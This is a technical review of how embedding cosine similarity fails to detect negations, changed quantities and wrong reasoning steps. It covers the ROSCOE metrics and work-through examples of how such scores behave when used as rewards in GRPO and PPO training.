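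Encoders do better when the edit changes what a sentence is about. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the sentence's words but means something else. An encoder succeeded only if it placed the sentence and its paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Two recent encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, succeeded almost every time when the distractor swapped one named entity for another. On a harder set, they still did best when the main object changed, and struggled when the edit altered only an attribute, such as colour or size, or a relation, such as who does what to whom.

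Both encoders are far larger than all-roberta-large-v1 and were trained extensively to judge similarity, so scale has not removed the problem. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training lets a model rely on the easiest signal that tells two texts apart, and a different object is usually an easier signal than a different relation between the same objects.

BERTScore, which does not average the tokens into a single vector, has a similar weakness. The researchers had a language model write texts that reused a document's words without summarising it. BERTScore rated these at least as highly as the genuine summary for 64% of documents. BARTScore, which scores a text by how likely a language model is to generate it, did so for 20%. Averaging the tokens therefore cannot be the only reason that shared words raise the score so much.

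### Separating wording from meaning

The early negation results can't show whether an encoder ignores negation, because lexical overlap, the share of words that two texts have in common, changes along with the meaning. When Blagec and colleagues negated a sentence, they kept almost all its words, but the sentences in their highly similar pairs were written by different people and had fewer words in common. An encoder that gives the negated pair a higher score may be ignoring the negation, or it may detect the negation but give more weight to the difference in wording.

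Frias designed his audit to vary decision and wording separately. He started from short statements, which he calls anchors, and paired each with four kinds of text, which either keep or reverse the anchor's decision in either close or distant wording. In a made-up example, the anchor is "The pressure in a sealed jar rises when the air is heated."

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
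| Same decision | The pressure in a sealed jar increases when the air is heated. | Warming trapped gas makes it push harder on its container. |
| Opposite decision | The pressure in a sealed jar falls when the air is heated. | Warming trapped gas makes it push more weakly on its container. |

Frias used two tasks. One is to judge whether two hypotheses are the same, and the other is to judge whether a rewritten instruction still respects the original constraint. Each task has 10 anchors and 10 pairs of each of the four kinds, for 80 pairs in all. He matched the overlap for each anchor without looking at any encoder's output, then ran nine configurations of seven encoders.

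He reports the results as AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a perfectly reversed one.

| What the cosine had to separate | AUROC across the nine configurations |
|---|---|
| Close from distant wording | 0.975–1.000 |
| Same from opposite decision, with overlap held fixed | 0.440–0.815 |
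| Same decision in distant wording from opposite decision in close wording | 0.000–0.040 |

The first row is a check that the method works. The close and distant texts differed greatly in wording, so near-perfect values are expected. When Frias compared texts with smaller differences in overlap, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93, which means that the cosine changes gradually with wording.

The encoders differ a great deal in the second row. The median was about 0.74 on hypotheses and 0.73 on instructions, so a typical configuration detected reversals, though imperfectly. The lowest value, 0.440, came from nomic-embed-text-v1.5 with its vectors cut to 256 coordinates, a configuration that a real system used. It scored 0.535 on the other task. The same model with full vectors scored 0.490 and 0.550, so the shortening alone did not cause the poor results.

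The third row uses the same texts and encoders, but follows the pattern of natural writing, in which reversals keep most of the words and restatements keep few. Under this pattern, every reversal scored above every faithful restatement in 13 of 18 combinations of configuration and task. Anyone who saw only this row would conclude that encoders rate opposite meanings as more similar than equivalent ones.

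The strongest encoders evidently do represent the difference between "rises" and "falls", but a test that lets wording vary hides it. Frias also compared total reversals with paraphrases that had the same overlap with the anchor (a Jaccard index of about 0.72). On hypotheses, the encoder bge reached an AUROC of 0.900 and mxbai 0.895, and several others scored above 0.8. On instructions, bge reached 0.790 and mxbai 0.820. In 29 of 36 comparisons with matched overlap, a reversal moved the embedding further than a paraphrase did.

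Frias nearly published the opposite conclusion, because he had found that reversals moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times less than full restatements in all 180 cases. He treated this as a main result until language-model agents reviewed his claims and found that he had compared reversals in close wording with restatements in distant wording. He suggests that the same confounder explains earlier reports of encoders that rate contradictions above genuine matches, including one by Blagec and colleagues.

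This objection applies less to HEROS's comparison of synonyms with antonyms, because both versions change the same word and leave the rest nearly untouched. HEROS finds that some encoders separate the two well and others poorly, which agrees with Frias's second row. Together, the two studies support the claim that many encoders can represent negation, to different degrees, but that in most of them a large difference in wording outweighs it. This is narrower than the common claim that embeddings cannot represent negation.

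The matched comparison shows what an encoder can distinguish. The naive comparison is closer to actual use, because the reversals and restatements people write do differ this much in overlap. An encoder can therefore do well on the matched comparison and still rank natural text wrongly. Frias found that the best cosine threshold for telling the same decision from the opposite one differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between close and distant wording, with a median difference of 0.26. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good pairs accepted and the share of bad pairs rejected, ranged from 0.450 to 0.700 at five thresholds taken from existing software and published advice. The median was 0.525, and guessing would again score 0.5.

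These figures come from only 10 pairs of each kind. The 95% interval for bge's 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 matched comparisons of reversals and paraphrases were clearly better than chance. One language model generated the pairs, mostly as short software and clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled them. The large difference between the second and third rows is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ranking of individual encoders could easily change on other texts.

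### A guard that approved everything

Frias also tested a working software guard that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. It raises an alarm if the cosine similarity falls below 0.60. He gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, 30 of them from a separate authoring session with no access to his texts or code. The guard missed all 56, including a change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.9608.

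The guard flagged none of the harmful rewrites partly because of its threshold. Every harmful rewrite had a cosine of at least 0.832, too high to trigger an alarm, and the guard also passed all 15 harmless rewrites. But a stricter threshold would hardly have helped. Even when Frias chose the best threshold using the test data itself, balanced accuracy was only 0.573 on his own texts and 0.550 on the separately written ones.

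The size of the failure depended on the type of edit. Here an AUROC below 0.5 means that harmful rewrites tended to get higher cosines than harmless ones:

| Harmful edit | Frias's own texts | Separately written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

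Negation is the best-known weakness of embeddings, but they did far worse on changes to modal words and quantities. These texts were not matched for word overlap. Replacing "must" with "should" leaves the rest of the sentence intact, while a harmless paraphrase may change half of it. The low values therefore show how well embeddings handle such edits in practice, but do not establish that the encoder cannot tell "must" from "should".

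Frias then tried three repairs, and wrote down his predictions and pass marks for the first two before running them. The first replaced the encoder with mxbai, one of the two best in the matched test, and kept the fixed threshold. The second used a small statistical model, with the cosine and the Jaccard index as inputs, to correct for overlap. The third used an entailment model, which takes both texts together and classifies one as implying, contradicting or being neutral towards the other.

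| Repair | Frias's own texts | Separately written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Better encoder, same kind of threshold | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine corrected for overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Entailment model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The second result surprised Frias, who had predicted that the correction would pass his threshold of 0.70 on the separate texts. The correction depends on a stable relation between overlap and meaning. In Frias's own texts, the harmless rewrites had overlaps with the original between 0.11 and 0.50, but in the separate texts the range was 0.06 to 0.79. The correction was fitted to one writer's habits and failed on texts by another writer. Someone who had tested it only on their own examples would have seen a score of 0.750 and put it into use.

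The entailment result is harder to interpret because the separate set contains only 10 harmless rewrites. This makes the 95% interval wide, from 0.36 to 0.71, so the classifier could be useless or moderately useful.

Frias did not test a more fundamental repair, retraining the encoder. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) further trained all-mpnet-base-v2, a relative of all-roberta-large-v1, on pairs that included negations. The new encoder's cosines had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ratings in a negation test set from the same project. HEROS gives a reason to expect some success, since encoders that had seen many contradictions in training were the most sensitive to them. But training on negations may not help with quantities or modal words, and a good result on a test set from the same project is weak evidence, as Frias's second repair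 shows.

### Errors in reasoning that the score is likely to miss

None of these experiments used reasoning traces. They used single sentences, short instructions, hypotheses and summaries, so the predictions below are inferences from them.

| Error in a trace about the jar or a triangle | Likely effect on the cosine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "The molecules move slower" for "faster" | Small drop, depending on the encoder | HEROS; Frias |
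| A hypotenuse of 16 cm for 13 cm | Small drop, unrelated to the size of the error | Deng and colleagues |
| Pressure causes the heating, instead of the reverse | Small drop, even with a large encoder | Rizwan and colleagues |
| "Must" for "may", or a missing condition such as "sealed" | Very small drop | Frias |
| An explanation of boiling instead of pressure | Clear drop | Rizwan and colleagues |

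The errors in the first four rows usually decide whether a derivation is valid. A trace that reaches the wrong result usually uses the right concepts and vocabulary but gets a sign, a number, a direction or a condition wrong. Such an error also makes up a smaller part of a trace of several hundred tokens than of the sentences that researchers tested. The errors that the score should detect most reliably, such as a wrong subject, are probably rare in a capable model's answers.

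Unlike the guard, a reward needs no threshold. It only has to score better traces above worse ones. How well it does this depends on how much the candidates' wording varies. In Frias's tests, the average cosine gap between the same and the opposite decision was between 0.0009 and 0.087, much less than the 0.26 by which wording typically shifted the best threshold. If one candidate happens to use the reference's phrases and another does not, that difference will probably affect the score more than a wrong step.

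But answers that one model writes to the same question may resemble one another closely. They would then overlap with the reference about equally, as in Frias's matched pairs, where the best encoders ranked reversals below paraphrases most of the time. In that case the choice of encoder would matter a great deal, and a good one might give a weak but useful signal about single wrong words. These experiments don't show which of the two situations is more common in training.

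Frias recommends testing one's own encoder on matched pairs before using such a score, and the same test can be applied to reasoning traces. One can make two copies of each of a few dozen reference traces, one with a harmless one-word change and one with a change of the same size that makes a step false. If the harmless copy doesn't have the higher cosine similarity to the original clearly more than half the time, the score cannot be expected to penalise that kind of error. Someone other than the person who chose the encoder should write the changes.

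## Comparing reasoning chains step by step, and agreement with human judgement

A single vector for a whole trace dilutes each step, so an obvious remedy is to encode the steps separately and compare them one at a time. Many of the 18 scores in *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a suite for automatically evaluating the step-by-step reasoning of large language models, work this way. The researchers also collected expert labels of reasoning errors and measured how well the scores agreed with them.

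### From matched steps to one number

Suppose that a trace h has steps h₁ to h_N and a reference r has steps r₁ to r_K. The alignment of one step with the reference is

> align(hᵢ → r) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, rⱼ)] / 2

The maximum picks the reference step most similar to hᵢ, and the rest of the formula moves the cosine from its range of −1 to 1 onto a range of 0 to 1. This halves every difference, so a cosine of 0.9 becomes an alignment of 0.95. Three of the suite's scores compare the whole trace with a reference:

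| Score | Formula | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Alignment | the mean of align(hᵢ → r) over the N steps of the trace | steps unlike anything in the reference |
| Missing Step | the minimum of align(rᵢ → h) over the K steps of the reference | a reference step without a close match in the trace |
| Semantic Coverage-Chain | [1 + cos(r, h)] / 2, with each text encoded whole | any difference that moves the overall vector |

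A single bad step lowers the mean alignment only slightly, but it determines the minimum. If nine of ten reference steps have an alignment of 1 and the tenth has 0.6, the mean is 0.96 and the minimum is 0.6.

Neither helps much when the bad step closely resembles the right one. Take the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm again, with this reference for its perimeter:

> 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square of the hypotenuse is 5² + 12² = 169.
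> 2. The hypotenuse is therefore 13 cm long.
> 3. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

A candidate copies the first step, wrongly gives the square root of 169 as 16, and carries the error forward to a perimeter of 33 cm. An encoder might produce the following cosines, which are invented but match the small drops we would expect from a changed number, given earlier experiments.

| | Reference step 1 | Reference step 2 | Reference step 3 |
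|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate step 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Candidate step 2 (16 cm) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Candidate step 3 (33 cm) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The three alignments are 1.000, 0.980 and 0.975. Reasoning Alignment is 0.985 and Missing Step is 0.975. If the two whole texts have a cosine of 0.98, the whole-chain score is 0.990. All three scores are close to perfect, even though the solution's answer is wrong. One reason is that taking the maximum matches each wrong step with the sentence it most resembles, which is usually the correct version of that step.

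Splitting the trace into steps may not make the average more sensitive to a changed token. Under the simplified model used earlier, where all token vectors are at right angles, changing one token in a step of n tokens leaves a cosine of (n − 1)/n and lowers that step's alignment by 1/(2n). The average over N steps then falls by 1/(2nN), the same drop as when all nN tokens are encoded as one text and the cosine is rescaled in the same way. For ten steps of 20 tokens, both scores fall by 0.0025, while the minimum step alignment falls by 0.025. Golovneva and colleagues fixed the random seed when they computed their scores, because the embedding-based scores otherwise varied by about 0.01 from run to run, which is four times the effect of the changed token on the average.

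### Errors planted in correct solutions

To find out which errors the scores detect, Golovneva and colleagues read solutions by GPT-3 and other models and sorted the mistakes into nine types: grammar, factuality, hallucination, redundancy, repetition, missing steps, incoherence, lack of common sense, and arithmetic. They then used twelve rules to add errors to half of the reference solutions in six datasets, which covered subjects from school science to competition mathematics. Some rules repeated, removed, reordered or negated a step, or inserted one from another problem. Others swapped names, broke the grammar, or changed numbers and arithmetic operations.

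They measured success with Somers' D. For a yes-or-no label such as "contains an error", D is the chance that a random intact solution scores above a random damaged one, minus the chance of the reverse. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 is no better than guessing. D equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so a D of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75.

When the scores compared each solution with its reference, almost every embedding score reached a D of 1.000 on at least one type of error in every dataset, but so did ROUGE-L. According to the paper's appendix, the intact half of the solutions were the references, so they got a perfect score by construction. A D of 1 then means only that every damaged solution scored below 1, even if it scored 0.999. Real correct solutions are worded differently from the reference and also score below 1, and this test does not show whether they would score above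 the damaged ones.

The failures are more informative because the test is easy. On EntailmentBank, a set of science questions with step-by-step proofs, Reasoning Alignment with the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 had a D of 0.056 for removed steps, −0.034 for shuffled steps and −0.001 for two swapped steps. Each remaining step still has an exact match in the reference, so the mean does not change. For the same reason, a trace that states one correct step three times has a perfect Reasoning Alignment score. Missing Step detected the removals, with a D of 0.993, but not the reordering or the steps inserted from other problems.

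ROUGE's D was exactly 0 when the damage changed only arithmetic operations, probably because common implementations discard symbols such as "+" and "×". The embedding scores dropped for nearly all of these changes, which is an advantage over counting words, although the test doesn't show how large the drops were.

The whole-chain score detected almost all changes to short solutions, including changes of order. With the SimCSE encoder, it did worse on MATH, a set of competition problems with longer solutions. Its D for a negated step was 0.743, compared with 0.998 for Reasoning Alignment with the same encoder. Since an intact solution scores 1, this implies that about a quarter of the negated solutions tied with the intact one. The most likely explanation is truncation, with the negated step falling beyond the encoder's input limit. Consistent with this, D was 0.999 for shuffling all the steps,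 which also changes the beginning of the text. This is a practical argument for encoding steps separately, whatever the effect on sensitivity to single words.

### Why the suite includes an entailment model

Most of the suite's scores compare a trace with the question or with itself rather than with a reference, which is often unavailable. This makes the test fairer, because the intact solutions no longer match the comparison text exactly. The score ROSCOE calls "Faithfulness" averages the alignment of each step with the sentences of the question. It does not measure whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

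Golovneva and colleagues computed this score with ready-made encoders and with one they trained themselves. They started from supervised SimCSE, which is built on RoBERTa, and continued its contrastive training for five epochs on the six datasets and a seventh. The training raised the cosine between a question and its correct solution and lowered the cosine between the question and a damaged solution. The damaged solutions replaced the contradicting sentences used in SimCSE's original training.

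The suite also includes two scores that use an entailment model to estimate the probability that two texts contradict each other. Self-Consistency is 1 minus the highest contradiction probability between any two steps of the trace. Source-Consistency is 1 minus the highest contradiction probability between any step and any sentence of the question. Both use the maximum because one contradiction is enough to undermine an argument.

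This table gives Somers' D for the alignment of steps with the question, using two encoders, and for Source-Consistency:

| Planted error | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Fine-tuned SimCSE | Entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from another problem, EntailmentBank | 0.786 | 0.392 | 0.289 |
| Negated step, EntailmentBank | 0.098 | 0.538 | 0.860 |
| Negated step, MATH | 0.025 | 0.614 | 0.215 |
| Changed number, MATH | 0.060 | 0.376 | 0.223 |
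| Changed operation, MATH | 0.048 | 0.415 | 0.123 |
| Removed step, MATH | 0.070 | 0.038 | −0.041 |

The off-the-shelf encoder detected steps that did not belong to the problem but performed close to chance on everything else. The entailment model was far better at negations in ordinary language, which justifies the extra computation, but it handled mathematics much less well. For example, "The square of the hypotenuse is 169" contradicts "the hypotenuse is 16 cm", but noticing this requires calculating 16². Checking steps in pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three statements are considered together.

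Fine-tuning greatly raised the values for negations, numbers and operations, but made the encoder somewhat worse at detecting irrelevant steps. This shows that an encoder can learn to react to small errors in reasoning. However, the training used the same twelve rules as the test, applied to other solutions from the same datasets. The encoder may have learned to recognise artificially damaged solutions, which may not resemble a model's own mistakes.

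### Agreement with expert readers

To identify real mistakes, five expert annotators labelled 965 reasoning traces by language models on five other datasets, marking each type of error in each step. They took about two and a half minutes per trace. Golovneva and colleagues had found it hard to get accurate labels from crowd workers, even at more than $30 an hour.

The most common problem was a missing step, which affected 396 traces, or 41%. Only ten traces contained arithmetic errors, seven of them in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The labels therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a score detects a wrong calculation. They provide more evidence about missing steps, which the suite failed to identify consistently without a reference. Self-Consistency was among the strongest scores for six of the seven types of error that occurred often enough to analyse, all except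 missing steps.

The scores correlate less strongly with the expert labels than with planted errors. For each dataset, the figures below are the highest Somers' D that a score reached on any type of error.

| Dataset | ROUGE-L | Best embedding score | Best entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages) | 0.278 | 0.824 | 0.584 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.252 | 0.638 | 0.345 |
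| e-SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.557 | 0.799 | 0.531 |
| CosmosQA (reading between the lines) | −0.441 | 0.658 | 0.444 |
| SemEval (everyday situations) | −0.478 | 0.535 | 0.372 |

Embedding scores perform best on every dataset, which Golovneva and colleagues present as evidence that ROSCOE outperforms older metrics. However, all five of the best embedding scores measure repetition. They compare the steps of a trace with one another and fall when two are nearly the same, without using a reference or even the question. The paper reports the strongest relation with redundancy, meaning steps that the answer doesn't need. The headline results therefore mainly show that cosine similarity can detect when a model repeats itself. This is useful and fits what encoders are good at, but it isn't evidence that similarity to another text measures sound reasoning.

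Scores that compared the steps with the question did worse. On GSM8K, the step-by-step versions with the fine-tuned encoder had correlations of at most 0.178, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.59. On CosmosQA, all of these scores had negative correlations with both ready-made encoders, from −0.198 to −0.515, so the traces with errors tended to be closer to the passage. This makes sense for questions whose answers the passage only implies, because a trace that repeats the passage without drawing the inference will be very similar to it. About half of the CosmosQA traces lacked a necessary step.

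The fine-tuned encoder's large gains on planted errors showed no sign of carrying over to real ones. Across the two families of embedding scores and five datasets, it had the highest correlation of the three encoders in only one of ten cases. This doesn't prove that training on damaged solutions is useless, because most of the highest correlations again come from repetition scores, which fine-tuning hardly affected.

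Each figure is also the highest correlation across several types of error, some with only a few examples, and picking the best of many correlations makes all the metrics look better than they would in use. A user would also need a threshold, and the suitable threshold differed between datasets. Within one dataset, intact and damaged solutions usually had clearly different scores. But a threshold of about 0.95, which detected repeated steps in EntailmentBank, would have flagged nearly all the solutions, including the intact ones, in EQASC, a set of common-sense questions.

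A later study compared answers directly with an expert's reference, although the answers were short and not chains of reasoning. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) had a model answer 715 technical questions, giving it one retrieved passage for each. They scored the answers by cosine similarity to the reference answer and by factual correctness, for which a language model counted the statements found in both answers and those found in only one.

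With one encoder, the average cosine was 0.88 when the system had retrieved the right passage and 0.82 when it had not, while factual correctness fell from 0.77 to 0.22. Because cosine values vary little, the gap of 0.06 is about 1.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.8 for factual correctness. But a score of 0.82 hardly looks like a failure, and another encoder gave answers from the right passage an average of only 0.57. Roychowdhury and colleagues concluded that such similarity scores are relatively unreliable to interpret, and that scores based on checking statements agreed better with their experts.

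### When the reference is only one of several solutions

A correct answer can also reason differently from the reference, and making the encoder more sensitive to errors cannot solve this problem. A second candidate for the triangle question might read: "The numbers 5, 12 and 13 form a well-known right triangle, so the missing side is 13 cm. Its three sides add up to 30 cm." It is correct and shorter than the reference, and it doesn't square any numbers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its two steps have cosines of 0.75 and 0.80 with their closest reference steps, the reference's first step has a cosine of 0.55 with its closest candidate step, and the whole texts have a cosine of 0.85.

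| Score | Copy with the wrong hypotenuse | Valid solution by another method |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Alignment | 0.985 | 0.888 |
| Missing Step | 0.975 | 0.775 |
| Whole chain | 0.990 | 0.925 |

The wrong solution gets the better result on all three scores, by the widest margin on Missing Step. Missing Step was best at exposing a gap, but it also counts a reference step as missing when the solution doesn't need it. ROSCOE's Redundancy score takes the minimum alignment over the steps of the trace, on the assumption that a step far from the reference is unnecessary, but such a step may be the central idea of another method.

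Step order raises a similar difficulty. Golovneva and colleagues found lower correlations on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles that can be solved correctly by combining facts and rules in different orders. Reasoning Alignment ignores order, so it doesn't penalize harmless rearrangements, but it also doesn't penalize an argument that uses a result before deriving it. Both kinds of reordering change the whole-chain score. To distinguish them, a score would have to represent which steps depend on which.

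How often this matters depends on how often correct solutions differ in method. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) give a rough estimate for difficult mathematics in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. They had a model with four billion parameters attempt 30 problems from AIME, an American competition, 16 times each. Another language model then judged whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. They showed it each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs it judged the same way both times. The solutions used different approaches in 11.1% of these pairs before training and 22.2% after training with their method.

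The estimate is based on only 25 pairs before training and 51 after. It also compares solutions by one model, which probably resemble each other more than they resemble an expert's. Still, if one correct solution in five uses a different method from the reference, a score that penalises different methods will be too low for many correct solutions. Adding more references and keeping the highest score helps only when one of them uses the candidate's method.

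Scores based on the question alone avoid the problem because they don't use a reference. But without a reference, an off-the-shelf encoder could barely distinguish a negated step in a mathematical solution from an intact one. The reference shows what a correct solution contains, but it also reflects one author's choice of method.

### Does a high cosine mean the same method?

Zhou and colleagues also tested what cosine similarity measures, using a newer and larger encoder than those in ROSCOE. Their method, EVOL-RL, trains a model without reference answers. It treats the most common final answer among many attempts as probably correct, then gives more credit to solutions whose embeddings are less similar to the others. This makes sense only if a low cosine indicates different reasoning and not just different wording, so they compared the cosines with the judgements of an independent model,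 DeepSeek-V3.2.

They embedded 64 solutions to each of 60 AIME questions with Qwen3-Embedding-4B. For each question, they sampled pairs of solutions from the top and bottom thirds by cosine similarity. The judge labelled whether the two solutions in each pair used the same mathematical approach.

| Length of solutions | Questions | High-cosine pairs judged the same | Low-cosine pairs judged different | Overall agreement |
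|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| 3,000 to 4,500 | 20 | 80.0% | 91.7% | 85.8% |
| 4,500 to 6,000 | 13 | 69.2% | 89.7% | 79.5% |
| Over 6,000 | 15 | 88.9% | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| All | 60 | 77.2% | 90.6% | 83.9% |

Overall agreement was 83.9%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was highest for the longest solutions, which is encouraging because encoders can handle long texts badly. The pattern is uneven, though, with a dip for lengths between 4,500 and 6,000, and each row covers 20 questions or fewer.

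Zhou and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the embedding "rarely flags two semantically distinct solutions as similar". The judge found different approaches in 22.8% of the high-cosine pairs, and in a third of those with the shortest solutions. The percentages are consistent with 180 high-cosine and 180 low-cosine pairs, three of each per question. If so, the judge would have called 204 pairs different, and 41 of these (20%) had high cosines.

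Only 9.4% of the low-cosine pairs used the same approach, so a low cosine between two of these solutions is fairly good evidence that their methods differ. EVOL-RL relies on this when it rewards dissimilar solutions. A score based on similarity to a reference relies instead on a high cosine indicating that the candidate reasons as the reference does, and the evidence for that is weaker.

Both error rates would probably be higher in practice, because the test left out the middle third of the pairs, where the cosine is least informative, and a training reward has to score those solutions too. The labels also come from a single language model, and a mathematician might disagree with them about which solutions use "the same approach".

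In a second test, Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 300 solutions, keeping every reasoning step but changing the language and notation. The rewritten solutions had an average cosine of 0.834 with their originals, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same question. An unchanged solution would have a cosine of 1, so rewriting lowered the cosine by 0.166, more than half of the 0.319 drop between different solutions. That is a larger effect than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they say that rewriting moves a solution "only marginally", and it agrees with Frias's finding that wording has a large effect on the score even when the encoder also represents meaning. It is unclear how many of the different solutions used different reasoning, since most pairs of correct solutions in the earlier check shared an approach.

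Even perfect agreement with the judge would not show that cosine similarity measures correctness, because the judge decided only whether two solutions used the same method. Most of the pairs probably contained at least one wrong solution, since models that Zhou and colleagues trained in this way on a similar set of problems solved between 16 and 19% of AIME problems per attempt. In the triangle example, the reference and the copy with the wrong hypotenuse use the same method, so a judge should label them as the same and their cosine should be high, even though the copy's answer is wrong.

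Zhou and colleagues illustrate their approach with eight attempts at one AIME problem. Six reached the same final answer and had very similar embeddings, while the two with other answers were further away. In that problem, different answers came from different lines of reasoning. They also discuss "almost correct" solutions, which follow the same path as the majority but fail at a minor step, and whose embeddings remain close to the majority's. EVOL-RL can separate these solutions from the majority because it groups solutions by final answer before it uses cosine similarity.

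## How the score is turned into a training signal

Training against a reference trace rewards similarity, the opposite of what EVOL-RL does. Developers can use the cosine as a reward in reinforcement learning, a loss on vectors, a way to rank sampled answers into preference pairs, or a label for training another model. Each use passes the encoder's errors to the trained model in a different way.

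### Why sampled text needs a policy gradient

Neural networks normally learn by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusting the weights to reduce it. This doesn't work when a policy writes text and an encoder scores it. The policy assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. A small change in a weight shifts those probabilities but leaves the already sampled text, and therefore its cosine, the same. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, give this as a reason for using reinforcement learning to train a model on Tibetan translation and headlines.

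The average reward over everything the policy might write changes smoothly with its output probabilities. Suppose the policy always copies the jar reference up to the last word, then writes "rises" with probability p and "falls" otherwise. If the cosines are 1 and 0.97 respectively, the average reward is 0.97 + 0.03p, so training should increase p, but the slope is only 0.03. Adding one point for the right final answer changes the average to 0.97 + 1.03p, which is about 34 times as steep.

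A policy gradient estimates this slope from samples:

> ∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇log π(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes the text y in response to the question x, R(y) is the reward, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. Each sampled text moves the weights in the direction that would make it more likely, in proportion to its reward. The formula doesn't require differentiating the encoder, which is used only to compute the reward.

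Cosines between texts are nearly always positive, so this formula alone would push up the probability of almost every sampled text. Implementations therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the usual reward for that question, and the result is called the advantage. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, for rewards in general, that a positive advantage makes the sampled text more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. When the reward scores a whole answer, every token in it gets the same advantage. If an answer has one false step and a high cosine, training reinforces the false step along with the rest.

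Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the baseline. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, Plashchinsky (2025) used PPO to train small GPT-2 models on short tasks, such as naming the opposite of a word, with a stronger model's output as the reference. GRPO needs no second network because its baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same question. Pappone and colleagues use GRPO and compare whole explanations. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, instead embeds each step and compares the generated steps with the reference steps by dynamic time warping, a method that matches sequences in order but lets one item match several. It adds this reward to separate rewards for the format and for an exactly matching answer.

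Rewards based on semantic similarity are older than GRPO. In 2019, John Wieting and colleagues trained translation systems on semantic similarity instead of BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and another group used BERTScore as a reward for summaries. Pappone and colleagues cite the summarisation work as a precedent.

### When the reasoning stays in vectors

SemCoT, which keeps its reasoning in hidden vectors, doesn't need a policy gradient, because the cosine changes smoothly with the generator's weights. He and colleagues minimise

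> L = λ L_sem + (1 − λ) L_pred

where L_sem is minus the average cosine between the generated and the reference reasoning, L_pred is the usual next-token loss on the right answer, and λ sets the balance between them. If u is the encoder's vector for the generated reasoning and v its vector for the reference, the slope of the cosine is

> ∂cos(u, v)/∂u = [v/‖v‖ − cos(u, v) · u/‖u‖] / ‖u‖

The bracket contains the part of the reference's direction that is missing from u, and it shrinks to zero as the two line up. A single example therefore gives a direction in which to move every coordinate, whereas a reward is one number for a whole text.

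An off-the-shelf encoder wouldn't work because it takes its own token vectors as input. He and colleagues built one from the middle five layers of the large model, with a pooling layer and a linear layer on top. They trained it to match each reference trace with a version condensed by GPT-4o-mini, using the condensed versions of other traces in the batch as mismatches. As with ordinary encoders, topic is usually enough to find the match, so this training does little to teach the encoder to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then freeze the encoder, so any pressure towards correct reasoning has to come from L_pred.

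*Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the cosine only in the first stage of training. A frozen model processes the question with a short written rationale, and the trained model learns to make the average of its "thinking token" vectors point the same way as the frozen model's average over the rationale. The loss is 1 minus the cosine between these averages, computed at several layers. The second stage drops the rationale and trains on the answers alone, so the model can move away from the reference if that helps it answer.

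### What GRPO does with four answers

GRPO calculates the advantage of answer i from the rewards r of its group. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth*, a paper on recognising emotions in video, write it as

> Aᵢ = [rᵢ − mean(r)] / [std(r) + ε]

where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They sample eight answers per prompt, as do Zhang and colleagues, while Pappone and colleagues sample six. Four are enough to show the arithmetic.

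This example adds a fourth answer, which wrongly explains boiling instead, to the three about the heated jar. The cosines are invented, and each answer's cosine is its only reward. The four rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.181.

| Answer | Cosine | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Wrong near-copy ("falls") | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
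| Correct, by the gas law | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Wrong, off topic | 0.45 | −0.30 | −1.66 |

The wrong near-copy gets the largest positive advantage, twice that of the paraphrase and six times that of the gas-law answer. The two correct answers are above average only because the off-topic answer lowers the mean. Without it, the mean would be 0.85 and training would discourage both.

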